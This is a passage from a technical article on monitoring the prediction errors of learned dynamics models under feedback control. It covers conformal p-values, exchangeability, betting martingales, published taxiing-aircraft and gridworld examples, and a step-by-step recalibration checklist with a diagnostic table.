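None of these tests involved a controller, and the theory doesn't extend to successive steps of a run, because it requires each new data point to be independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. A vehicle's next state depends on which state came last, so the condition fails. Prinster and colleagues omitted this condition from earlier versions of the paper, then added it with a counterexample in which the third of three coin flips depends on the order of the first two. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second is below one half, a bettor can expect to gain 8.3% on the third.

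Using one step from each rollout satisfies the condition if the controller is fixed, but not if the controller's margin depends on the order of past misses, as it would with the adaptive threshold of Gibbs and Candès.

### Comparing like with like

The engineer can avoid weights by comparing each error in B only with calibration errors from B. If the error depends only on the region, the resulting p-values are uniform for any mix of regions, so a new controller cannot set off the alarm by changing the mix. These p-values also detect the rain sooner, because errors from A no longer dilute the evidence. A bettor with ε = −1 reaches a wealth of 100 after about 68 visits to B, or 136 steps in all.

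Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, take this idea further and bet on the next state itself, given the current state and action. Their model must give a range of probabilities for each possible next state. A bet is fair if its expected payout is at most 1 for every probability in that range. It stays fair however the controller chose the action, so feedback cannot cause more false alarms than the limit allows. The steps don't need to be exchangeable or independent.

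In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip is fair, because the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the success rate of rightward moves to 0.95 and the agent always moves right, repeating this bet grows wealth from 1 to 20 in about 67 steps.

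The same wind lowers the success rate of leftward moves to 55%. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the overall success rate is 75%, the middle of the model's range. In that case, a monitor that uses only the model's predicted probabilities cannot detect the wind. Estimating every transition separately would reveal it but would require many visits to each cell. Kurečka and colleagues instead let the bets depend on features such as the agent's position, which combines evidence from similar transitions. In a version where the agent usually moves left, this cut the average time to an alarm from about 2,100 steps to 350.

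The paper's tests covered 925 simulated cases. In the 148 where the model was right, the false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. In the other cases, the paper's general-purpose monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true dynamics raised an alarm, while two older types missed 15.8% and 21.5%. The method is harder to apply to a neural network that returns a single predicted state, because it gives no probabilities to bet against.

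### Martingales on a taxiing aircraft

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses two martingales to diagnose faults in an aircraft that taxis by camera. One monitors the images, and the other monitors the perception system's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline. A worn sensor should change only the images, whereas a new airport should change both the images and the estimates. The operator would replace a worn sensor, but would retrain on new data for a new airport.

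Each martingale is a bet that a neural network can tell new samples from old ones. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 13 guesses. In simulation, it took an average of 14.9 for added image noise and 21.7 for a new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for conformal martingales. There were no false alarms.

A new taxiing controller could still cause this monitor to make a wrong diagnosis. If the controller steered the aircraft along a different line, both the images and the estimates would change, and the monitor would attribute the change to a new airport. Neither martingale compares the aircraft's movement with what a model predicts from its state and action.

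### A check on closed-loop runs

A martingale suits continuous monitoring. For a check at a planned time, the engineer can freeze the deployed controller, including its margin, and do the following:

1. Run 100 independent rollouts and count coverage, using one random step from each, or each rollout's largest error if the guarantee covers whole runs. If true coverage is 90%, the count will be within about six percentage points of it 95% of the time. If the threshold came from only 99 calibration scores, a gap of up to eight points could still be chance.
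2. Count misses in each region against that region's own threshold. For the two-region vehicle, B's threshold of 2.7 misses 10% of errors on a dry road and 32.5% in the rain, or about 5 and 16 of 50 visits. The shared threshold of 0.964 misses 68% and 76%, which are too close to tell apart with 50 visits.
3. Compute the effective sample size of the likelihood-ratio weights. At 36, weighted coverage has a standard deviation of about five points, and at 225 about two.
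4. Count the infinite prediction sets, and work out coverage without them, since they always count as covered.

The results point to different repairs:

| Coverage | Misses within regions | Weights | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | As in calibration | Large effective sample size, few infinite sets | The controller goes where the model is poor | Reweight the old scores |
| Too low | As in calibration | Small effective sample size or many infinite sets | The controller goes where there are few old scores | Recalibrate on the new rollouts |
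| Too high | As in calibration | Any | The controller avoids places where the model is poor | Reweight or recalibrate if the margin blocks useful routes |
| Any | More than in calibration | Any | The dynamics have changed, or the model lacks an input | Recalibrate, and retrain if the new margin is too wide |
| Any | Too few visits to judge | Any | Unknown | Collect data there before relying on the threshold |

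If the shield uses the threshold as its margin, ordinary weights are no longer exact, and recalibration is the safer choice.

Misses can become more common within a region even when the physics have not changed. In the earlier pedestrian example, a new controller causes larger errors for the same model inputs. Splitting the misses by the car's action would show that the controller caused the increase, because the miss rate for each action would be the same as before. The fix is then to add the action to the model's inputs and retrain.

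A retrained model needs new calibration rollouts, run under the controller that uses it, because its errors and the planner's routes may both have changed.
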